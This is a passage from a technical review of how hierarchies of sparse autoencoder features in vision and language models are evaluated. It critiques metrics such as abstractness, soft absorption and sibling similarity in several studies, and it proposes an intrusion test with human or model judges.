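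The expert-based SAE got an abstractness of nearly 0, where random scores would give 0.5. This means its children were less coherent than their parents on almost every edge. In one example, the parent fired on living rooms and kitchens, while the images for one of its children had no recognizable subject. Grandien and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the quality of the child features, not the arrangement of the tree. The SAE's design guarantees that a child fires only with its parent and that each active parent has an active child, so the SAE can score well on activation implication and refinement frequency even when the children are meaningless.

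### When a strong child weakens its parent

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term absorption. Building the graph from high-coverage edges excludes most cases in which the parent does not fire. This leaves soft absorption, in which the parent still fires but gets weaker as the child gets stronger.

Suppose five photographs each contain 10 units of the general fruit direction, and the apple feature has absorbed part of that direction, so each unit of apple activation supplies half a unit of fruit. The fruit feature supplies the rest.

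| Photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple feature | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Fruit feature | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The fruit feature is active on all five photographs, so activation implication is 1. But it is at least as strong as the apple feature on only three of the five, so activation dominance is 0.6. The conditional correlation is −1, so someone who used the fruit feature to find pictures of fruit would rank the clearest apples last.

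The conditional correlation was positive on average for every SAE that Grandien and colleagues tested, but it was negative for a substantial number of parents. Matryoshka training reduced ordinary absorption but didn't eliminate soft absorption. In the nested-sparsity SAE, absorption didn't clearly increase or decrease with depth. Grandien and colleagues suggest that the pressure to use few features may cause absorption, and that a less sparse SAE with consistent activations could be more useful than a sparser one without them.

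Low activation dominance has other possible causes. A model can assign high confidence to an image showing an egg but lower confidence to a chicken having laid it, so Grandien and colleagues expect the parent feature to activate more strongly than the child on average, not on every image. The comparison also assumes that the two features use the same scale. Halving the length of a child's decoder vector and doubling its activations leaves the SAE's reconstructions unchanged but can lower activation dominance. Conditional correlation is better evidence of soft absorption because it uses only the order of the activations.

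### Deep levels full of near-duplicates

Sibling similarity is highest when all the children are the same feature. Grandien and colleagues therefore also measured how often siblings fire together, using the Jaccard index. This index divides the number of images on which both features fire by the number on which at least one fires. If two features each fire on 100 images and fire together on 67 of them, the index is 67/133, or about 0.5.

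On CLIP, siblings had an average index of 0.024 in the plain SAE and 0.320 in the nested-sparsity SAE. About 1,700 features in the nested-sparsity SAE, roughly half of its graph, had an index above 0.5 with their closest sibling. The repetition starts on the second level. Top-level features averaged 0.065 with their closest neighbor, while features on levels 2 to 4 averaged between 0.46 and 0.49.

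This casts doubt on the only deep graph in the study. In the same SAE, abstractness declined with depth, while refinement frequency and sibling similarity rose. Near-copies of a parent would produce that pattern, because they fire whenever the parent does, resemble each other, and are no more specific. Grandien and colleagues instead describe the deep levels as features with increasingly subtle hierarchical relations, and note that the index can't distinguish very similar features from redundant ones. Someone would have to look at the images to find out how many of the 1,147 deep features add anything.

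A low index is weak evidence that siblings differ. Two features that are each active on 1% of images, independently of each other, have an index of about 0.005. Siblings in the plain SAE average 0.024, which is low but still more overlap than unrelated features would have. The expert-based SAE scored 0.000 on CLIP because it allows only one child of each parent to be active at a time.

### A check on the ImageNet tree

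To test whether their scores can detect a real hierarchy, Grandien and colleagues applied three of them to ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose 1,000 classes belong to a human-made tree of concepts. They used up to 1,000 images per class and treated each class as a feature that is active on the images in that class. Abstractness was 0.94, sibling similarity 0.86, and monosemanticity 0.69.

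The abstractness result shows that the score works on clean classes. A general class includes images from several narrower ones, so its images are nearly always more varied. But some SAE features fire on random pictures, and no ImageNet class is a random set of pictures, so the check doesn't test how the score handles noise. It also doesn't compare the real tree with a shuffled one. If most narrow classes are more coherent than most general ones, many wrong edges would pass too.

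*Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* uses the ImageNet tree to test whether the features in vision models follow this known hierarchy, whereas Grandien and colleagues used it to test the scores.

The sibling similarity of 0.86 is hard to interpret without knowing the score for unrelated features. Grandien and colleagues calculated this random baseline for each SAE by averaging the similarity over its features.

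| SAE | CLIP | DINOv2 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| EWG-SAE | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Matching-pursuit | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| Expert-based | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.74 |

On CLIP, two random features of the expert-based SAE are almost as similar as two sibling classes in ImageNet, probably because many of its features fire on a mixture of unrelated images. The average of such a mixture is close to the average of the whole collection, so these features all look alike. Topics also look alike when half of every topic's probability goes to "the".

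Corrected for chance in the same way as activation coverage, a sibling similarity of 0.86 would be about 65% of the way from chance to the maximum in the plain SAE but only about 10% of the way in the expert-based SAE.

### How much of each score is built in?

The activation implication score largely reflects how the edges were selected. Grandien and colleagues kept only edges with a weighted coverage of at least 0.9 on one set of images, then measured unweighted coverage on another. A high score shows that the edges hold up on new images, but not that they are hierarchical. The dense feature that *Tree SAE* describes, which fired along with features on many subjects, would also score high. Pruning also affects the scores. When Grandien and colleagues kept the small fragments and the parents with hundreds of children, the graphs grew, but monosemanticity and refinement frequency fell.

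To see how much depends on the rule, they also built graphs with masked cosine similarity. This produced a graph for the matching-pursuit SAE, with these scores:

| Score | Matching-pursuit SAE on CLIP |
|---|---|
| Abstractness | 0.03 |
| Sibling similarity | 0.80 (random baseline 0.65) |
| Activation implication | 0.12 |
| Activation dominance | 0.94 |
| Refinement frequency | 0.40 |
| Conditional correlation | 0.34 |

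Grandien and colleagues conclude from the low abstractness that this hierarchy has no semantic meaning. Yet its siblings are more alike than random features, and its activation dominance is close to perfect. Dominance is calculated only from images where both parent and child fire, which excludes the 88% of images where a child feature fires without its parent. Reporting dominance alone could therefore make this hierarchy look excellent.

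Abstractness has its own weakness, which is that incoherent features score as general ones. If two random photographs have a similarity of 0.5, a feature that fires on random photographs has a monosemanticity of about 0.5. Placed under the fruit feature, which has a monosemanticity of 0.77, it would wrongly look more general than its parent. It would also look like a suitable parent for fruit, apple and almost any other feature. Turning the expert-based SAE's tree upside down, so that its noisy features became the parents, would raise abstractness from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

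The random baseline of 0.5 for abstractness is probably too low as well. Coverage makes the more frequently active feature the parent, and a feature that fires on more images usually fires on more varied ones. Random pairs could therefore score above 0.5 if the more frequent feature were always the parent. A fairer baseline would use random pairs whose features fire as often as those in the real pairs.

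Refinement frequency tends to rise with family size, even if the children are unrelated to the parent. With 64 of about 6,100 features active on each image, an average feature fires on about 1% of images. If a parent had 13 unrelated children, at least one of them would be active on about 13% of its images, and with 100 unrelated children the figure would be about 65%. This effect matters for SAEs with larger families, but it doesn't explain the high score of the nested-sparsity SAE, whose parents have only 4.5 children on average. Grandien and colleagues give no random baseline for refinement frequency, activation implication or conditional correlation. Shuffling the edges, as in the permutation test for topic trees, would supply all three baselines.

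They do report one score that uses the whole graph, the correlation between how similar two features' images are and how deep their lowest shared ancestor lies. It is much like the Concept Similarity Correlation of Wullschleger and colleagues. On CLIP, all the scores were low: 0.25 for the nested-sparsity SAE, 0.22 for nested dictionaries, 0.19 for the plain SAE, 0.08 for the expert-based SAE and 0.02 for EWG-SAE. In a graph with two levels, the score can only measure whether similar features tend to have the same parent.

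### Parents that are the sum of their children

In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) applied similar measures of joint activation to language models. Their model, HSAE, which is different from the expert-based SAE, trains four SAEs of increasing size on the same activations, from 2,048 to 16,384 features. It links each feature to one in the next smaller SAE. Training pushes a parent's contribution toward the sum of its children's, which is close to the additive rule that Wang and colleagues used for topics.

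They measured activation coverage, which is the probability that the parent fires when the child does, and the probability that the child fires when the parent does. They also predicted that a parent is active whenever at least one of its children is, and counted how often this was wrong. The baseline was four SAEs trained separately and then linked by the same rule. Each cell gives HSAE first and the baseline second.

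| Language model and layer | Parent fires when child does | Child fires when parent does | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 0.75, 0.65 | 0.40, 0.33 | 23.2, 34.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 0.77, 0.66 | 0.43, 0.34 | 21.3, 36.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.80, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.40 | 19.4, 30.6 |
| Qwen3 4B, layer 18 | 0.35, 0.31 | 0.20, 0.18 | 28.7, 46.4 |

HSAE does better in every comparison, and Luo and colleagues call the results consistent across models. But on Qwen3, parent features were inactive on about two-thirds of the tokens where their children were active. Most of the Qwen3 edges would presumably fail the 0.9 threshold used by Grandien and colleagues, and many of the Gemma edges probably would too.

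The last column seems to count wrongly predicted features per token. About 50 features are active on each level, so predicting that no parent ever fires would give about 50 errors. HSAE made 21.3 errors, which is much better, and the baseline made 36.1, which is only somewhat better. The count also grows with the number of active features. With about 100 active per level, HSAE made 46.3 errors and the baseline 78.9, so models with different sparsity aren't comparable on this measure.

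Much of HSAE's advantage comes from training it on what the test measures. Without the loss that ties parents to their children, errors on layer 13 rose from 21.3 to 29.7. Leaving the worst-matching 20% of features without a parent also helped. When Luo and colleagues forced every feature to have one, errors rose to 24.0. Some features may not belong in any tree, but the reported averages cover only the parent-child links that were kept.

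The scores also can't distinguish a hierarchy from repetition. The four SAEs all reconstruct the same activations, so the same feature can easily appear in two of them. If a parent's only child were a copy of it, both probabilities would be 1 and there would be no wrong predictions. In a topic hierarchy, measuring parent–child diversity would reveal the copy. Luo and colleagues don't report a similar score for parents and children, although they found that siblings fire together no more often than in the baseline. Their examples do become more specific from parent to child. One general feature for time has a child for daily timescales, which has children for "today" and "tonight", for the word "day", and for parts of the day.

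### Families among scientific abstracts

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared parent–child links with sibling links. They trained SAEs on embeddings of about 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 machine learning abstracts. *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* (Ye, O'Neill and colleagues, 2024) is a workshop paper on the same approach.

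In their view, children should often fire with their parent but rarely with each other, so they divided the average co-occurrence of a parent and its children by the average co-occurrence of the children with one another. The median ratio for astronomy was between 6.9 and 11.8, depending on the SAE. For machine learning, it was between 1.2 and 3.5.

The method used to find families largely guarantees a ratio above 1. O'Neill and colleagues connected the features by their strongest co-occurrences in a tree without loops, and pointed each edge from the more frequent feature to the rarer one. If two siblings had been linked more strongly to each other than one of them was to the parent, the tree would have connected the siblings instead. The machine learning SAE's ratio of 1.2 is therefore barely above the minimum.

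Large ratios can also arise without any hierarchy. Suppose three features are active independently, one on 12% of 100,000 abstracts and the other two on 1% each. The frequent feature would be active with each rare one on about 120 abstracts, and the two rare ones would be active together on about 10. The ratio is 12, as high as the best result for astronomy. The frequent feature would also pass the threshold for a link with each rare one, since O'Neill and colleagues required a coverage of only 0.1. Their ratio would be more informative if they divided each co-occurrence by the number expected by chance.

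Between 23% and 41% of the features belonged to a family that a language model could describe well enough to predict when its members would fire. O'Neill and colleagues also counted co-occurrence over whole abstracts, which can link features just because their subjects are mentioned together, such as telescopes and galaxies.

### Nearly identical siblings in SAE++

In *SAE++*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) build the upper level from decoder vectors instead of activations. They train one SAE with 20,000 features on a model's activations for images, and another with 10,000 features on the decoder vectors of the first. Each lower feature's parent is the upper feature that responds most strongly to its decoder vector. In one example, features for trucks and jeeps have the same parent, which they label "vehicles".

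Their score, Hierarchical Mono-Semanticity (HMS), is nearly the same as sibling similarity but averages over all images rather than the 20 strongest. SAE++ had the highest mean in all twelve combinations of three models and four image collections. On Qwen3-VL, a model for images and text, the median was 0.9999 for both ImageNet and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

These medians are suspiciously high. A cosine similarity of 0.9999 corresponds to an angle of less than one degree, and separate features for trucks and jeeps should be further apart. Two duplicate features would score 1, and so would two features that fire only on the same image. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that HMS doesn't penalize duplicated concepts.

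The median also describes very few features. On ImageNet with Qwen3-VL, only 162 upper features had at least two children, and these families contained about 11,300 lower features. The smaller half of the families had at most four members each, so that half held at most 324 lower features, about 3% of the total. The largest family had 763 members but counted no more toward the median than a family of two.

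To test whether SAE++ outscored the other models only because of how it assigns parents, Zhao and colleagues discarded every model's families and regrouped the decoder vectors with the same clustering method. The table gives mean HMS on Qwen3-VL before and after regrouping. The other rows are older designs that differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity, apart from the Matryoshka SAE.

| SAE | ImageNet: original, shared clustering | COCO: original, shared clustering |
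|---|---|---|
| SAE++ | 0.778, 0.703 | 0.980, 0.933 |
| P-annealing | 0.639, 0.177 | 0.126, 0.223 |
| Matryoshka | 0.584, 0.175 | 0.461, 0.706 |
| TopK | 0.155, 0.163 | 0.151, 0.124 |
| JumpReLU | 0.076, 0.572 | 0.121, 0.347 |

SAE++ stays in first place, so its decoder vectors seem to form tighter groups. Duplicates would also form tight groups, so this control doesn't rule them out. The grouping method strongly affects the other models' scores. JumpReLU goes from the worst score on ImageNet to the second-best without any change to its features, which means its original score mostly reflected a poor way of assigning parents.

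HMS doesn't involve the parent, so it can't show whether "vehicle" is more general than "truck". Zhao and colleagues provide other evidence by intervening in the model, which isn't possible with a finished topic tree. They set all the features in a family to high values and checked whether the concept appeared in the model's description of an image. Four language models judged that it did 71% of the time on average. The rate was 60% for the strongest single feature from the same family and 41% for matched features from a Matryoshka SAE.

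This shows that the features in a family can push the model's output in the same direction. It isn't clear evidence of a hierarchy, because changing several features at once is a stronger intervention than changing one, and changing several duplicate features would have the same effect. The random comparison also changed only one feature. A better control would be an equally large group of random features, or the same family with a few members replaced by features from elsewhere.

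### Images and text

Grandien and colleagues have only tested their protocol on images. Even in their experiment with the language model Gemma-4, they gave it pictures without text and read its activations at the positions of image patches. Zhao and colleagues also describe their evaluation as limited to visual concepts. The results for text come from Luo and colleagues, O'Neill and colleagues, and the tests of Tree SAE and competing methods, all of which use different measures. Li and Ren proposed EWG-SAE for language models, so its poor results on image embeddings don't show that it fails on text.

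The four scores for joint activation need only activations, so researchers could apply them to tokens right away. Monosemanticity and sibling similarity would be harder to transfer because they need a measure of how similar two inputs are. Researchers could compare embeddings of the passages around active tokens, but a passage may have little to do with why the feature fired. For example, a feature that fires only on closing brackets is very specific, but its passages could be about any topic. Abstractness would then rank it as more general than a feature for sport.

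## Can people or language models judge whether one feature belongs under another?

Embeddings compare whole passages, but a feature often fires on a single word or symbol. A person who sees closing brackets highlighted can tell that the feature is narrow, whatever the surrounding text is about. Several research groups have asked people or language models to judge single features this way, and a few have asked about the parent-child links between features.

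### Can judges tell what a feature responds to?

Judging an edge requires understanding both of its features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested how well judges understood single features with a version of the intruder task. A judge saw five short excerpts with some tokens highlighted. In four of them, the highlighted tokens activated the feature. The fifth was an intruder that didn't activate it. Random guessing would find the intruder 20% of the time.

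Paulo and Belrose themselves judged 56 features of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model, and found the intruder 65% of the time on average. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. People who hadn't designed the task might do worse.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked the features much as the human judges did, with a rank correlation of 0.85, but Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, found only 27% of the intruders. A score based on embeddings of the excerpts agreed far less with the human results (a correlation of 0.48, compared with 0.84 for Claude). Paulo and Belrose think this is mainly because the score gives too little weight to the active token.

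Paulo and Belrose may have made the task easier by highlighting random tokens in the intruder. A judge could sometimes pick out the intruder because its highlights made no sense, without understanding the feature.

Features of other kinds of models can be harder to interpret. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied a similar five-item test to a model that predicts protein structure. Only 61 of 141 features scored significantly above chance, although about seven would be expected to by luck alone.

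### Do people see a connection?

Wittenmayer and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to judge 990 edges from their graph of image features, which links features that fire on the same patches, along with 110 random pairs that had no edge between them. For each feature, workers saw the three images that activated it most, with the active regions marked. They rated how related the two features were, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). The researchers planned to have five people rate each pair. Workers rated most of the pairs from the graph as mostly or fully related.

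The random pairs can't serve as a baseline for this result, because Wittenmayer and colleagues used them to filter out careless workers. They excluded anyone who rated a random pair above 3, which left 158 people. In the remaining data, no random pair could have a score above 3, however related the two features looked.

The filter is also more likely to exclude workers who rated more pairs. Each batch of 20 questions contained two random pairs on average. Someone who clicked at random would have a 40% chance of rating each of them above 3, so they would pass the filter after one batch 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). A careful worker who saw a genuine connection in 5% of the random pairs would have a 64% chance of being excluded by the end of ten batches. It would be better to use some random pairs to exclude workers and others to calculate the baseline.

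The workers also rated only how related the features were. Features for apples and bananas would probably score high, though neither is the parent of the other.

### Which feature is more general?

Wittenmayer and colleagues checked direction by showing a language model, GPT-5.5, the five strongest images for each feature in 1,000 linked pairs. They asked it whether both features had a consistent subject and, if so, whether one was a kind or part of the other.

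| GPT-5.5's verdict | Edges |
|---|---|
| At least one feature has no consistent subject | 273 |
| Both are consistent, but neither is clearly the parent | 351 |
| Same direction as in the graph | 300 |
| Opposite direction | 76 |

Wittenmayer and colleagues report that the graph's direction matched GPT-5.5's in 80% of the pairs for which GPT-5.5 chose one (300 of 376). Guessing would give 50%, so the graph usually has the direction right when there is a clear one. But GPT-5.5 confirmed only 30% of all edges. The 351 pairs without a clear parent are a bigger concern than the 76 reversed ones, because GPT-5.5 identified what both features were about but found no hierarchy between them.

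This test included no random pairs, so it is unclear how often GPT-5.5 would label two unrelated features as parent and child. Wittenmayer and colleagues also don't mention varying the order of the two features. If the parent always came first, a tendency to choose the first feature would raise the accuracy.

Shen and colleagues asked a different model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, whether the child's concept was a subset or a more specific version of the parent's. They gave it a label and three excerpts for each feature, but did not tell it which method had produced the edge. A separate step had labeled each feature on its own, so the labels could not have been chosen to fit an edge. The table shows how many of 800 edges Qwen accepted for each method.

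| Source of the edges | Accepted |
|---|---|
| AG-SAE (their own model) | 615 (77%) |
| Standard SAEs, edges added afterward | 553 (69%) |
| HSAE | 455 (57%) |
| Matryoshka SAE, several parents allowed | 243 (30%) |
| Matryoshka SAE, best parent only | 194 (24%) |
| Tree SAE | 186 (23%) |

Edges added to standard SAEs afterward did better than those built into HSAE and Tree SAE. But some of the added edges may connect copies of the same feature, because the standard SAEs were four separate dictionaries trained on the same activations. Every set is a subset of itself, so a judge who takes the question literally should accept an edge between copies.

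The low figure for Tree SAE also shows that Qwen doesn't accept everything. Unless Tree SAE's edges are worse than random, Qwen would accept no more than about 23% of random pairs. It is less clear whether Qwen would reject a reversed edge, because the prompt specifies which feature is supposed to be the parent and Shen and colleagues didn't include reversed pairs.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) uses a stricter test, with a written rule for each feature. An edge from fruit to apple passes only if the fruit rule matches the tokens that activate the apple feature and the apple rule doesn't match the other tokens that activate the fruit feature. A reversed edge should fail, as should an edge between two copies of the same feature.

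When the upper feature fired on more than 10% of tokens, only 3% of pairs passed. None passed when the researchers replaced the upper feature with another that fired about as often. A very vague rule for the upper feature, such as "any noun", would match almost any child's tokens, so if the rules had been that vague, some of these control pairs should have passed too. The paper found that placing each child under the smallest specific feature that contains it produces a reliable hierarchy, which fits the evidence that very dense features make bad parents.

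Neither Wittenmayer and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues appear to have checked whether people agree with the language model's judgments about edges. Paulo and Belrose found strong agreement about single features, but a model that can identify what a feature responds to could still be bad at judging which of two features is more general.

### What the judge doesn't see

People who judge a topic see its most probable words, which are part of the topic itself. To judge a feature, they have to rely on a label or a few selected examples.

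Labels written by language models can make a bad edge look good. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* notes that automatic explanations tend to be too broad and to overlook features with several meanings. The time feature in *Tree SAE*, for example, fires strongly on "today" and weakly on "Republican". Someone who read the label "words common in news reports" would probably accept a feature for political parties as its child, but someone who read "expressions of time" would not. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* tests labels by looking for sentences that don't activate the feature but closely resemble ones that do. A label that also fits these sentences is too broad.

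A feature's label can also be derived from the edge it is supposed to help evaluate. Wittenmayer and colleagues use the parents' vectors to name a child, so any child of a potato feature is likely to get a name related to potatoes. A judge who saw only the names would then find the edge convincing even if it were wrong. Their user study avoided this by showing images instead of names.

Examples can mislead in a different way, because researchers usually choose the strongest ones. In the study by Paulo and Belrose, human accuracy was 78% for the strongest activations, compared with 65% overall. In another version of the test, all five excerpts activated the feature, but the intruder came from a different tenth of the feature's activation strengths. When four excerpts came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weak one 51% of the time. Text that activates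 a feature weakly can therefore look noticeably different from the feature's top examples.

Judging features by their top three images can hide a real hierarchy as well as a false one. If a fruit feature fires most strongly on apples, its top three images may all show apples, and a judge will see no difference between it and its apple child. Soft absorption can instead keep apples out of the fruit feature's top images. Either effect could account for some of the 351 pairs in which GPT-5.5 found no clear parent.

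Parent features are also harder to interpret than their children, and three images can't represent a parent with a dozen children. Wittenmayer and colleagues found slightly lower consistency ratings for features that fired more often, probably because general concepts appear in more varied images.

### A proposed intrusion test for feature edges

Adapting the topic intrusion task used to evaluate CATHY could avoid many of these problems. The following design is a proposal that none of the studies above used.

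1. Pick a random edge whose parent has at least three children. Use the child on that edge and two of its siblings as candidates.
2. Add an intruder from a nearby branch, such as a child of the most similar other parent. It should fire about as often as the three real children and have no edge to the parent in the question.
3. Represent each feature by five excerpts, one from each fifth of its activation strengths, and highlight the tokens that activate it. Don't use the same excerpt for two features.
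4. Ask which candidate doesn't belong under the parent. Give other judges the same four candidates without the parent.
5. Show a separate group of judges only the parent and the child from step 1, in random order and without saying which is which. Ask which is more general, and let them answer "neither" or "they are the same".
6. Mix in questions built the same way from a shuffled graph, in which each child has a randomly assigned parent.

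The rule against repeated excerpts matters more for features than for topics. A child fires mostly on inputs where its parent also fires, so the two could share an excerpt, and judges could match the texts without understanding either feature. Where possible, the parent's excerpts should come from inputs on which none of the candidates is active. Judges would then have to recognize that "Lily" belongs with "Mary" and "Jane".

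Matching the intruder's frequency to that of the other features prevents judges from picking it out only because its excerpts are more varied. This matching should be done within each question, without restricting the whole study to a narrow range of frequencies. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* describes an earlier comparison that found no difference between stable and unstable features. Matching by frequency had put both groups in a high-frequency range where hardly any features were interpretable.

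Unreadable features would spoil many questions. If one in seven features is unreadable, as the results of Paulo and Belrose suggest, all five features in a question will be readable only 46% of the time, since (6/7)⁵ ≈ 0.46. The study should therefore first run a single-feature intruder test on each feature and report how many edges it drops as a result. Without that count, a graph in which half the features are meaningless could score well on the other half.

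The shuffled questions check whether the design itself reveals the answer. Their three "children" are no more related to the parent than the intruder is, so accuracy should be 25%. If it is clearly higher, something other than the edges must be revealing the intruder. Judges should also answer the generality question for shuffled pairs, with the more frequent feature as the parent, to show how often they call a feature more general just because it fires on more varied text.

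### How many edges are enough?

Guessing finds the intruder 25% of the time. For a true accuracy p and a 95% margin of error m, the number of independent edges needed is about

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / m²

With p at 50%, where the margin of error is widest, a margin of ten percentage points requires about 97 edges and a margin of five points requires about 385. A study of 97 edges could distinguish 50% from guessing, but it would be less useful for measuring how much the parent helps. If separate samples of 97 edges were used with and without the parent, the margin for the difference would be about 14 points. Using the same edges for both groups of judges would usually reduce that margin.

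As with topics, adding judges reduces the margin of error less than adding edges does. If two judges' answers correlate at 0.5, using three judges instead of one on each of 97 edges would reduce the margin only from ten points to about eight.

Edges from the same parent aren't fully independent either, so each edge in a study should ideally have a different parent. But on CLIP, the plain SAE's graph had only 225 parents, so a study of 385 edges would have to reuse some of them.

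Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Three judges rating 385 edges would give 1,155 answers for each version of the question. Wittenmayer and colleagues planned for 5,500 ratings in their relationship study and paid ten cents per question, or about $550. Questions with five features would take longer to answer, however.

### What a pass or a failure would show

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
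| Accuracy is well above 25% and drops without the parent | People can see what the children have in common with this parent |
| Accuracy is just as high without the parent | The siblings belong together, but there is no evidence that they belong under this parent |
| Accuracy is high, but judges don't find the parent more general | The features are related, but they may be copies or siblings |
| Accuracy is near 25% although the features are readable | The edges are bad, the intruders fit too well, or people don't see the connection |

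Judges' mistakes can help explain a failure. If they keep choosing the same child from the graph as the intruder, its edge is probably wrong. If they say all four candidates fit, the intruder may be a true child that the graph missed because of absorption.

People can also reject an edge that accurately describes the network. Many judges would probably object to the parent that joins swimming pools and billiard tables, but someone trying to predict CLIP's errors would want to know about it. Grandien and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic scores don't fully capture whether a hierarchy is meaningful to people, and recommend having people inspect the hierarchy as well.

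Conversely, judges might accept an edge that plays no part in the network's computation. Fruit and apple features can fire on the right texts even if the network never uses one in connection with the other. Testing whether it does requires changing the activations and observing the effect. Shen and colleagues did this for single features that detect a word's first letter. Adding such a feature raised the score of its letter relative to the other letters by 4.79 on average, and removing it lowered the score by 3.91. The features affect the output, but the experiment didn't test any edges. To test the edge from fruit to apple, one could remove the apple feature and check whether the model still treats the word as the name of a fruit.
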